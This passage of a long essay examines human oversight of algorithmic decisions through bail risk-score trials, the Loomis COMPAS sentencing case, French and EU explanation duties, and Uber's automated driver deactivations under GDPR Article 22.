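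*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how randomisation gets around the selective labels problem. Because the cases were divided at random, about the same share of people in each half would have behaved well on a signature bond. Suppose this was 800 out of 1,000. If judges gave signature bonds to 600 of these people without the PSA and 620 with it, they set bail needlessly for 200 people without it and 180 with it. The difference is 20, and it would still be 20 if the true number were 700 or 900. The researchers can therefore measure how much the PSA changed needless bail without knowing how much needless bail there was.

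Comparing the judges with the PSA alone is harder, because judges decided every case in the trial. Only cases in which the judge and the PSA disagreed affect the comparison. When the judge released someone despite a recommendation of bail, court records show what that person did. But when the judge set bail despite a recommendation of release, nobody knows what the person would have done if released, so the researchers had to allow for every possibility and calculate a range.

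The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. Judges who did not see the PSA's recommendation departed from it in 30% of cases, and judges who saw it departed from it in 25%. Seeing the recommendation moved judges towards it but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. Judges set cash bail in 25.6% of cases with the PSA and 25.2% without it. Following the PSA alone would have meant cash bail in about 36% of cases, with substantially more needless bail and no significant fall in the number of people who got into trouble after a signature bond.

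Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a large language model from 2024, and asked it to choose. It too would have set bail needlessly more often than the judges did, but much stronger models now exist, so this is weak evidence of how a current one would do. The published version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), still presents all of these results as an illustration of the method, because they come from interim data.

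The final results were similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the PSA modestly changed decisions. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. But the PSA had no detectable effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. The prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the PSA too, so the trial measured its effect on the whole hearing, not only on the judge.

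Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argues that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that people can oversee it. Dane County gathered this kind of evidence but did not wait for the final report. A county memo, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that every eligible defendant in custody would have a PSA from January 2020, four years before that report.

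### How both results can be true

Most judges did worse than the risk score in the mid-Atlantic city, while the judges in Dane County did better than it. The results differ partly because the two studies made different comparisons.

Suppose that 25 out of 100 people would get into trouble if released without bail. A judge sets bail for 25 people, 10 of whom are among those 25. That makes 30 errors, because 15 people face bail needlessly and 15 who should have faced bail are released without it. A score ranks people exactly as the judge does, but its accompanying rule recommends bail for 36. It might catch 13 of the 25, which makes 35 errors, with 23 needless bails and 12 mistaken releases. The Dane County method uses the recommendations unchanged, so it would favor the judge, who is less strict but no better at telling who would get into trouble. The method of Angelova and colleagues would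 first reduce the number of bails under the score to 25, and the result would be a tie because the rankings are the same.

Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because the PSA's extra bail decisions did not significantly reduce mistaken releases. The PSA also seems to have been a weak predictor in Dane County, where Griffin and colleagues found that people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates, but the score in the mid-Atlantic city predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. The decisions also differed, since Angelova and colleagues looked at whether a person stayed in jail, while Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at whether the judge set cash bail, which some people paid before going home.

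The studies also treated needless detention differently. Angelova and colleagues didn't have to decide how bad it is, because they compared each judge with a score that would detain the same number of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how bad a needless bail must be for the judge to be the better choice. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the judge is preferable when a needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times as bad as a new violent offence. Below those thresholds, for example if a violent crime is considered ten times as bad as a needless bail, the trial doesn't show whether the judge or the PSA is better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the PSA.

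If needless bail and new violent crime are weighted equally, the Dane County judges pass the test for error correction, because they decided better than the PSA alone. They did not achieve synergy, since they decided no better with the PSA than without it. The typical judge in the mid-Atlantic city fails the error-correction test.

### People and AI in other tasks

Similar results appear outside the courts. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 74 studies of people working with AI on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI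 when the AI was better. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t* adds that AI alone did better on decision tasks, while combinations did best on creative ones.

When the AI does better than the human and better than the two combined, human involvement fails the test for error correction. But the experiments in the meta-analysis predate current AI models, so its averages are now mainly of historical interest.

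Berger and colleagues checked whether participants in the 74 studies had been able to learn, and found that typically they had not. The usual experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and never revealed the right answers. Only 10 of the studies included conditions that did. The combination did better than the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations when participants were told the right answers, and worse by 0.17 when they were not, but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

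The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its output. The combination was 0.30 standard deviations ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it, though only the second figure is clearly different from zero. Explanations may do harm if people cannot learn when to believe them. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

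Judges get feedback late, and only about the people they released. A judge who detains too many people never sees a case that proves it, so the selective labels problem makes it harder for judges to learn as well as for researchers to measure their decisions. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly informing judges about released defendants who got into trouble. On its own, that might teach judges to detain more people. A fairer report would also list defendants who came to every hearing after the judge released them against the recommendation.

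### What counts as an error

In the mid-Atlantic city, the law lets judges consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct. A judge might still accept a slightly higher risk and release a single parent so that the children can stay at home. By the law's standard that is a mistake, and it makes the judge look like a poor predictor. Angelova and colleagues recognise this possibility, and they repeated their analysis for groups of defendants divided by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the score. This makes it unlikely that judges were just favouring one of those groups, but the analysis had no separate group for parents or for people about to lose a job.

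Other reasons have more to do with the judge than with the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright thinks the recommendation may have changed the consequences a judge could face for a decision, since the judge can presumably point to it if something goes wrong. Elections also seem to matter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before they faced re-election. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and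 pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

A misconduct rate doesn't show whether a judge was protecting a family or a career. It may not even show which decisions did any good. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would have got into trouble on a signature bond. But Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail would improve the behavior of only about 5% of people arrested in Dane County, and that the rest would behave the same either way. Bail for someone who would miss court regardless therefore counts as correct, although it doesn't prevent the missed hearing. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that removing it would require stronger assumptions.

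We can judge whether overseers correct errors only if people agree on what an error is. Agreement is easier for bail than for most legal decisions, because bail has few official aims and a court can observe at least some of the results. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* contrasts bail with sentencing, where judges must also balance retribution and mercy. Later events cannot prove that a judge got that balance wrong.

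## The Loomis sentencing case: giving reasons for a decision

A judge who sends someone to prison can tell them why. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence that the judge had based partly on a risk score that nobody in the courtroom could fully explain.

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the shooting charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them.

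Before sentencing Loomis, Judge Scott Horne received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks on a scale of 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new offence, and a violent offence. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor still cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his history on supervision, and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible total of seventeen and a half.

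Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing because, he argued, the use of COMPAS had denied him due process. Northpointe kept how the program weighted facts a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether his scores were accurate. The scores described a group of similar offenders instead of him, and they took gender into account. His expert witness testified that the court did not know which state's population COMPAS had compared him with.

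The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, including how many times he had gone back into custody while on parole (at least five, according to the form). He could not check how the program turned those answers into a score, but the court thought it was enough that he could dispute the result. It held that group data could help a judge reach an individual sentence if the judge weighed it with other facts. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, but the court found that using it made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender.

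The court limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. They may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report containing a score must include warnings that the weighting is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population. The report must also state that some studies raised concerns about the program's treatment of minorities, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

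These limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides that someone cannot live safely in the community will often send them to prison, so a score that informs the judgment about safety also affects the decision to imprison. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction makes sense only if it is possible to tell which of the two a judge has done.

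### Causes and reasons

The cause of a decision need not be a reason for it. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Eren and Mocan, who found that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. The defeat helped to cause the extra punishment, but no judge could offer it as a reason.

A reason can also support a decision without having played any part in it. A long criminal record may be a good reason for a prison sentence even if the judge never read it. But to justify the sentence, the judge must give the reason they actually based it on, and that reason must be a good one.

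Suppose two men with the same criminal record each steal a car and flee from the police through a busy street. The first man has friends with criminal records, so his risk score is 9, while the other man's is 3. The judge imprisons anyone who scores above 7 and gives everyone else probation. To explain the first man's prison sentence, the judge writes that fleeing through a busy street put lives at risk. An appeal court would probably accept this as a relevant and sound reason for prison, but the other man did the same thing and got probation. If the first man later found a video showing that the street was empty, his sentence would stay the same, because it depended on the score and the street was not a factor in the score.

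The Wisconsin rule requires judges to give independent reasons that support the sentence, but a judge can choose the sentence based on the score and find such reasons afterward. The requirement does at least rule out sentences that only the score could support.

When Loomis challenged his sentence, Horne said that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that Horne had given the score little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. Both sides therefore accepted that the other reasons were enough to support the sentence, but that doesn't establish which reasons Horne acted on.

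Horne's statement is weak evidence about that. He made it while defending his own decision, and it covers only what he would have done without a score. He did not say what he would have done with a low one. He said the high score reinforced his view that Loomis was unlikely to succeed on supervision. If a low score could have weakened that view enough to make probation possible, the sentence depended partly on the score, and Loomis had good reason to want to know how Northpointe's program had produced the score.

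### A test for justification

An overseer's involvement serves the purpose of justification if it meets three conditions:

- The overseer's reasons could have changed the result. If the facts behind them had been different, the decision might have been different too.
- The overseer accepts the reasons. They consider them good grounds for the decision and would apply them to the next similar case.
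- The reasons are specific enough to answer. A defendant can do little with "you are a high risk", but can dispute a claim that he returned to custody five times while on parole.

Crootof and colleagues hold that a person whose role is to justify a decision does not need the power to change it. This is right when a program applies a known rule. A clerk who cannot change the result can still explain that a benefit stopped because the recipient's income exceeded the limit. That reason affected the result, because the program would have continued the payment if the income had been lower. But if the program's method is secret, the clerk cannot report its reasons. The clerk can offer only their own, and these could have affected the result only if the clerk had the power to change it.

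Horne had that power. He seems to have accepted the reasons he gave. Loomis could answer the reasons about his crime and his record, but he could not properly answer the one based on the score because he did not know what had raised it. It is uncertain whether Horne's other reasons could have led him to a different sentence, because the record does not show what he thought before he saw the score.

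Courts could get better evidence if judges wrote down a provisional sentence and their reasons for it before opening the risk report, then recorded and explained any change. In the heart-sound experiment, committing to an answer first did not make physicians more accurate overall. It would still help with justification, because it would record what the judge's own reasons supported. Courts could also compare many cases. If people with similar crimes and records received different sentences depending on their scores, while judges wrote the same reasons for all of them, those reasons would not explain the difference.

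Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, would have required judges to discuss the score's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would give an appeals court more to examine, but it would also require judges to know something about the program. Abrahamson pointed out that the Supreme Court itself lacked this knowledge. Its members repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the subject.

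### Testing the warnings

The court hoped its warnings would help judges decide how much weight to give a score. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience but no legal training, and used fifty past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend and decided whether to grant bail.

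The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the people who later reoffended. The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings into plain language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

The estimates may have moved too little to change anyone's mind about bail, or the decisions may have depended on something else. Either way, an overseer who read the warnings might describe the risk differently in their written reasons and still make the same decision. The participants were not judges, and they were deciding on bail instead of a sentence, so the experiment cannot show how a judge like Horne would respond. But Horne's own case is not encouraging, because the report in front of him already included a warning against using the scores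 to decide on prison, and he still listed the risk assessment among his grounds for ruling out probation.

The warnings also give judges little to act on. A judge who learns that some studies have found racial disparities in the scores still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much. To correct it, the judge would need to know what produced the score or have better evidence about the defendant.

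### The French and European duties to explain

In 2018, France's parliament gave public authorities more freedom to make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that officials would stop assessing each person's situation. They also feared that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules, so officials would not know which rules they had applied.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), a ruling by France's constitutional court, upheld the law because it contained safeguards. The authority must state in each decision that an algorithm produced it, and must disclose the algorithm's main features on request. If a protected secret prevents the authority from disclosing how the algorithm works, the authority may not make decisions by that algorithm alone. An official handling an appeal within the administration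 may not rely on the algorithm alone either.

The authority must also understand and control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it processed their case. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that an algorithm which can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval cannot be the sole basis for a decision. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, had proposed the duty to explain in order to keep officials from using algorithms they could no longer master or explain, and gave deep learning as an example. A neural network that stops learning before an authority starts using it does not revise its own rules, so the ruling does not ban all deep learning, but somebody must still be able to explain how the network processed a particular person's case.

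The French rule is stricter about secrecy than the Wisconsin one, because officials can't make up for a secret method by attaching a warning. But its conditions apply only when the algorithm decides alone, so they would not have helped someone in Loomis's position, because a judge formally made the decision. An authority could therefore avoid them by having an official sign off on each result, even if that official had no reasons of their own.

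In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed her as a poor credit risk. The firm told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. This explanation did not account for the refusal because, according to the Vienna court that heard her case, it suggested that she was creditworthy.

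In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data in an automated decision, so Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached its actual result. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it gave to each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding months to check them against. The Court of Justice ruled that handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the firm might instead show how far different personal data would have changed the result. This comes close to the first condition for justification, since it identifies facts that could have made a difference.

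The court also refused to let companies use trade secrecy as a general excuse. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Loomis had no such procedure available to him. An independent expert could have examined COMPAS's weights without making them public and told the judge what had raised Loomis's scores.

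The European ruling protects people from false explanations, but an accurate explanation can still reveal a bad reason. The expert in the Austrian case listed the woman's date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data to be disclosed. If a firm told someone it would have accepted them if they lived in a different street, they would know what caused the refusal, but the firm would not have shown that their street was a fair reason to refuse them a phone. The Wisconsin rule, by contrast, requires a judge to give good reasons but doesn't ensure that those reasons determined the sentence.

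### Reasons people accept

Crootof and colleagues also see justification as a source of legitimacy. They cite a 2021 study in which Martin and Waldman found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Perceived legitimacy depended even more on whether the decision-maker had gathered the data for that particular decision or obtained it from a third party that had aggregated it. Attitudes to AI may have changed since the study, which was done before chatbots came into wide use.

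These findings concern what people accept, which is different from what is justified. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that a person in the loop might make a decision appear more legitimate whether or not their explanation is accurate. A claimant could accept an unjustified benefit cut because the official explaining it is kind and confident, while another might remain furious after hearing the true and sufficient reason for a cut. An agency that judged its overseers by satisfaction surveys would favour the first official, and some people with good grounds for appeal might not appeal.

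Acceptance still matters, because courts and agencies work badly when people do not trust them. Martin and Waldman's result on data suggests that an agency may gain more trust by collecting the right information for each decision than by adding a person at the end. Better information can improve the reasons for a decision as well as how people receive them, but the survey result alone cannot show that the reasons have improved.

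### Are human reasons any better?

A sceptic can object that human reasons are often rationalisations too. Crootof and colleagues cite Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, who point to behavioural research showing that people may not know why they made a choice, even when they think they do. The judges in the football study presumably did not mention football in court, and may not have realised that it affected them. If so, a judge's written reasons may be no more reliable than a program's output as an explanation of the sentence.

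The objection is right that a judge's sincere account of their own reasoning cannot prove that a stated reason determined the result, which is why Horne's assurance was not enough. But Strandburg, whom Crootof and colleagues also cite, argues that institutions require people to give reasons precisely because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. A defendant can try to disprove a written reason, and an appeal court can review it. In Wisconsin, an appeal court can overturn a sentence if the judge relied on facts not in the record or on an improper factor such as race. A judge who expects that review may also find, while writing, that they cannot defend the decision they had in mind.

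These benefits depend on the judge being willing to change the decision when the reasons don't support it, though they don't require perfect self-knowledge. If a judge will follow the score regardless, writing reasons only teaches them to defend it better. Appeals may not expose this, because the defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. That is difficult when the judge's account is plausible, and harder when the program's weights are secret.

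In 2023, Crootof and colleagues wrote that algorithms often cannot give satisfying reasons for their results. Language models can now write fluent, specific reasons for almost any decision. But a model, like a judge, can give a good reason that had no effect on its answer, so its explanations need testing too. Testing is easier with a model. An auditor could give it the same case a thousand times, changing only the number of parole failures, and see whether the recommended sentence changed. Nobody can do that with a judge, who would remember the case. A model that passed this test could meet the first and third conditions more reliably than many human overseers.

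The second condition is harder for a machine to meet. A system can apply the same reason to the next case and reconsider when someone shows that a fact was wrong, which would give people much of the practical benefit of an overseer who accepts the reason. It is less clear whether the system considers the reason a good one. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether a person's address should count against them at all, but they could decide this once for the whole system, much as French officials must approve any change in an algorithm's rules before relying on the algorithm alone. Justification would then require a person in each case only where the approved rules do not settle which reasons to use. Sentencing in Wisconsin is such a case, because the judge must weigh the gravity of the offence, the offender's character and the need to protect the public, and the law does not fix how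 much each should count.

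## Uber's dismissed drivers: the right to a human decision

Between 2018 and 2020, Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Three of them apparently had no contact with anyone at the company beforehand, whereas Eric Loomis had appeared before the judge who sentenced him. Uber told each driver that the decision was final, but it described what the driver had allegedly done in only one of the messages. The four sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, with the support of a British drivers' union.

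The suspicion came from a program called ERAF, which checked drivers against dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, gives the example of a driver who cancels many rides in a short time, which might be "cancellation fraud". Uber said that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Its protocols required them to look for facts beyond the software's findings, and De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that Uber closed an account only if both agreed.

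In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description, found "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

The court had several grounds. Uber said in its privacy statement that it made automated decisions when deactivating users it had identified as fraudsters. The messages to the three drivers mentioned no concrete conduct. The risk team worked in Kraków, Poland, and TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's complaint that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the team's members had. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had talked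 to a driver after a temporary block and based the final decision on that conversation.

Uber maintained that its process included meaningful human review, and the two employees may have considered the files. But the court expected the company to show what its staff contributed, and a description of the procedure wasn't enough.

The fourth driver had an interview before Uber closed the account. The court found it plausible that a person had really intervened, so this driver lost. According to Metikoš's *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the court also held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision covers only fully automated decisions. The three drivers who had met nobody therefore won the right to learn which factors had counted against them and how heavily, but the driver who was interviewed did not. Metikoš prefers the Austrian regulator's broader reading, because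 an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The three drivers still had to wait, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply, which cost it €584,000 in penalties.

### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber for decisions made without even a nominal human reviewer. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud, and had blocked or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The case began when a human rights organisation took a complaint from 171 French drivers to CNIL, the French regulator. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) puts the fine at €824,990,000 and describes the central finding as a "complete absence of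 human intervention".

The AP also found that Uber had not properly informed drivers about these automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). PPC Land dates the conduct to 2018–2022 and reports that Uber has since stopped it and has filed an appeal. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber's statements that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021 and that it "no longer" removes drivers permanently by automation alone. The AP has not published a total for the temporary blocks.

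Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at these decisions "first". A blocked driver earns nothing through Uber while waiting for a review, and a reviewer who later restores the account can't give back the lost weeks. A company may have good reason to let software block a driver immediately if a passenger is in danger. That is harder to justify for low ratings, which build up slowly enough for somebody to read them before the driver is blocked.

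### From data shadows to Article 22

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule that Uber broke to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. In 1995 a European directive turned the idea into a general right not to be subject to automated decisions. It has been Article 22 of the GDPR since 2018.

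In *Minding the Machine* (2001), the data protection scholar Lee Bygrave examined the reasons for the 1995 rule. In its first proposal, from 1990, the European Commission worried that people would lose any influence over decisions about them if powerful institutions based those decisions only on a "data shadow", the profile that a person's records leave behind. A driver's shadow might show twelve cancelled rides in an evening, but not that the app kept sending the driver to a street the police had closed. In 1992 the Commission added a second worry, that officials would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and give up their responsibility for the decision. The first worry concerns dignity, because the person affected has no say. The second is closer to what researchers now call automation bias, and putting an official in charge does not remove it.

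Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It gives people a right to a human decision unless full automation is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention afterwards, put their point of view and contest the decision.

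### When a score is the decision

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, with one company producing a score and another acting on it. SCHUFA, a private German agency, scores people on how likely they are to meet their payments. In 2018 a person with a negative score asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. The agency gave only a basic outline because it treated its method as a trade secret. If SCHUFA only supplied the score and a bank made the decision to refuse credit, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA. It might not have applied to the bank either, because an employee there might have approved the refusal.

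Biber describes how Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union, answered this in March 2023. In his view, the score "tends to predetermine" what the bank does, so the bank's own step is purely formal and applicants are affected as soon as the agency scores them. Under a narrower reading, people could not use their rights to information and correction against the company whose calculation had harmed them. In December 2023 the court ruled along these lines, holding that a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

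Whether SCHUFA has made a decision therefore depends on what its customers do with the score. Suppose one bank refuses everyone below a certain score, and another checks low scorers' bank statements and lends to a third of them. The same score would be a decision at the first bank but probably not at the second. At other banks, staff can depart from the score but rarely do. A loan officer there might check each file and usually find the score convincing, or might never look at the files. Counting refusals can't distinguish these cases, but it would help to know whether the officer gathers any information that could lead to a different answer.

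The ruling also affects organisations that follow the AI Act. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an organisation can meet the Act's requirements for human oversight and still be making an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. An overseer with the right training and an override button may still rely on the score. The Amsterdam appeal ruling suggests that at least some courts will not accept the token human approval that worries Baum and Laux as a human decision.

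### Respect or a hearing

If the two employees in Kraków had read every file carefully and checked the facts but never contacted a driver, would they have treated the drivers with respect?

Perhaps they would, according to the strong dignity argument, which holds that a decision by another human being is a form of respect in itself, because only a person can grasp what it means to lose a livelihood. Its defenders make it most forcefully about weapons that choose whom to kill. An Italian court came close to this view in 2019, in a case about an algorithm that had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts and had moved some parents of autistic children from Calabria, in the far south, to Prato in Tuscany. As Biber recounts, the Administrative Court of Lazio held that even a perfect computer procedure could never replace the inquiry and judgment of a physical person. Its objection therefore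 can't have been about mistakes. But it rested partly on a claim about ability, that only a person can carry out such an inquiry, and that claim may become false. Five months earlier, Italy's Council of State had accepted automated procedures in a related case, as long as judges and citizens could understand the rules behind them.

On the weak dignity argument, a human reviewer matters because they let the driver hear the accusation, answer it and perhaps change somebody's mind. The silent reviewers failed by this standard, however careful they were. A machine could meet it, since current language models can ask a driver what happened that evening and follow up on the answer. If Uber gave one the power to restore accounts, the driver might get a better hearing than the risk team ever offered. A defender of the strong argument would reply that nobody has heard the driver, because the system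 doesn't understand what losing an income is like. The two sides disagree about whether being heard requires a listener who understands or only a process that responds to what the person says.

However good machines become, the strong argument faces the problem that humans can be indifferent or contemptuous. An official who sneers through an interview insults the driver in a way that a program cannot. So even if only a human can show respect, having a human involved is not enough. On the weak argument, an overseer's involvement serves dignity if the affected person learns what the case against them is, can answer it before the decision takes effect, and gives that answer to someone who considers it and can change the result. The fourth driver, unlike the others, was interviewed before the account closed. Whether the interview met the other conditions depends on what Uber disclosed in it and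 whether the interviewer was open to persuasion.

People's reactions partly support both arguments. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues gave participants invented cases, such as a refused loan and a frozen bank account, and asked how just the decisions seemed. The participants applied much the same ideas of justice as people apply to human decisions. They objected to arbitrariness, to being judged by what other people had done, and to the indignity that the title describes, which is close to the Commission's worry about data shadows. But automation also softened some objections. The style of explanation mattered mainly to people who had seen several styles and could compare them. The study is now of historical interest because its participants had never talked to a capable chatbot. They were also judging invented cases, which is different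 from losing an income.

### How regulators test the reviewer

If a token human doesn't count, regulators need a way to tell token review from real review. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities published guidelines that require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. In March 2025 the AP consulted on more detailed draft guidance, under which reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm and must do so when a case warrants it.

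The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the same question in a report of 14 September 2026, which Crick (2026) discusses in *Human rights in the loop*. The committee concluded that the mere presence of a person is not enough. In its view, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

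These criteria don't all serve the same purpose, and Uber's evidence about the three drivers was weaker on some than on others.

| Criterion | What it requires | Purpose it mainly serves | What Uber could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can change the result | Error correction, and dignity if there is a hearing | Either employee could block a closure by disagreeing |
| Competence | The reviewer can recognise a wrong result | Error correction | Nothing clear about qualifications or knowledge |
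| All relevant data | The reviewer looks beyond the system's output | Error correction, individual judgment | A protocol requiring it, but no proof that staff followed it |
| Independence | The reviewer forms a view of their own | Error correction, justification | No explanation of how staff influenced the result |
| Timing | The review comes before the decision takes effect and leaves time to think | Dignity, error correction | A review before closure, by Uber's account |
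| A hearing | The affected person can answer first | Dignity | No evidence of contact |

The 2017 guidelines' demands for authority, competence and data are mostly about getting the answer right, and a reviewer could meet them without speaking to the driver. The Amsterdam court went further and treated contact with the driver as evidence that a human had taken part. This is reasonable, because an interview leaves evidence that silent thought does not. But it means the court used a test of dignity to decide whether a human had made the decision at all, and a company whose skilled reviewers work only from files could fail that test.

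The six criteria in the table do not cover accountability. Rijo describes the purpose of Article 22 as keeping a human answerable, but two anonymous employees in another country could meet all six, because none requires anyone to tell the driver who made the decision.

In Britain, where most of the drivers worked, the law has changed since their case. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so the rule against rubber-stamping is now in the statute. But organisations may now make most such decisions, even significant ones, only if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

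In Baum and Laux's terms, British law has largely moved the person from a gate to a switch. Uber's software could now close a British driver's account without anyone reviewing the decision, and a person would have to get involved only if the driver objected. The driver may get a better hearing than the three in Amsterdam had, but only after the income had stopped. The EU may move in a similar direction. In November 2025, in the same package as its amendments to the AI Act, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions for lawful automated decisions. Under the proposal, an organisation could let software alone decide even where a human could have made the decision.

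### A right to a better machine

Aziz Huq, an American law professor, doubts that people should have a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about decisions by the state, he examines four arguments for one: humans are more accurate, people should take part in decisions about them and receive reasons, machines do not treat people as individuals, and machine decisions do wider harm to society. He finds that none justifies a general right. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

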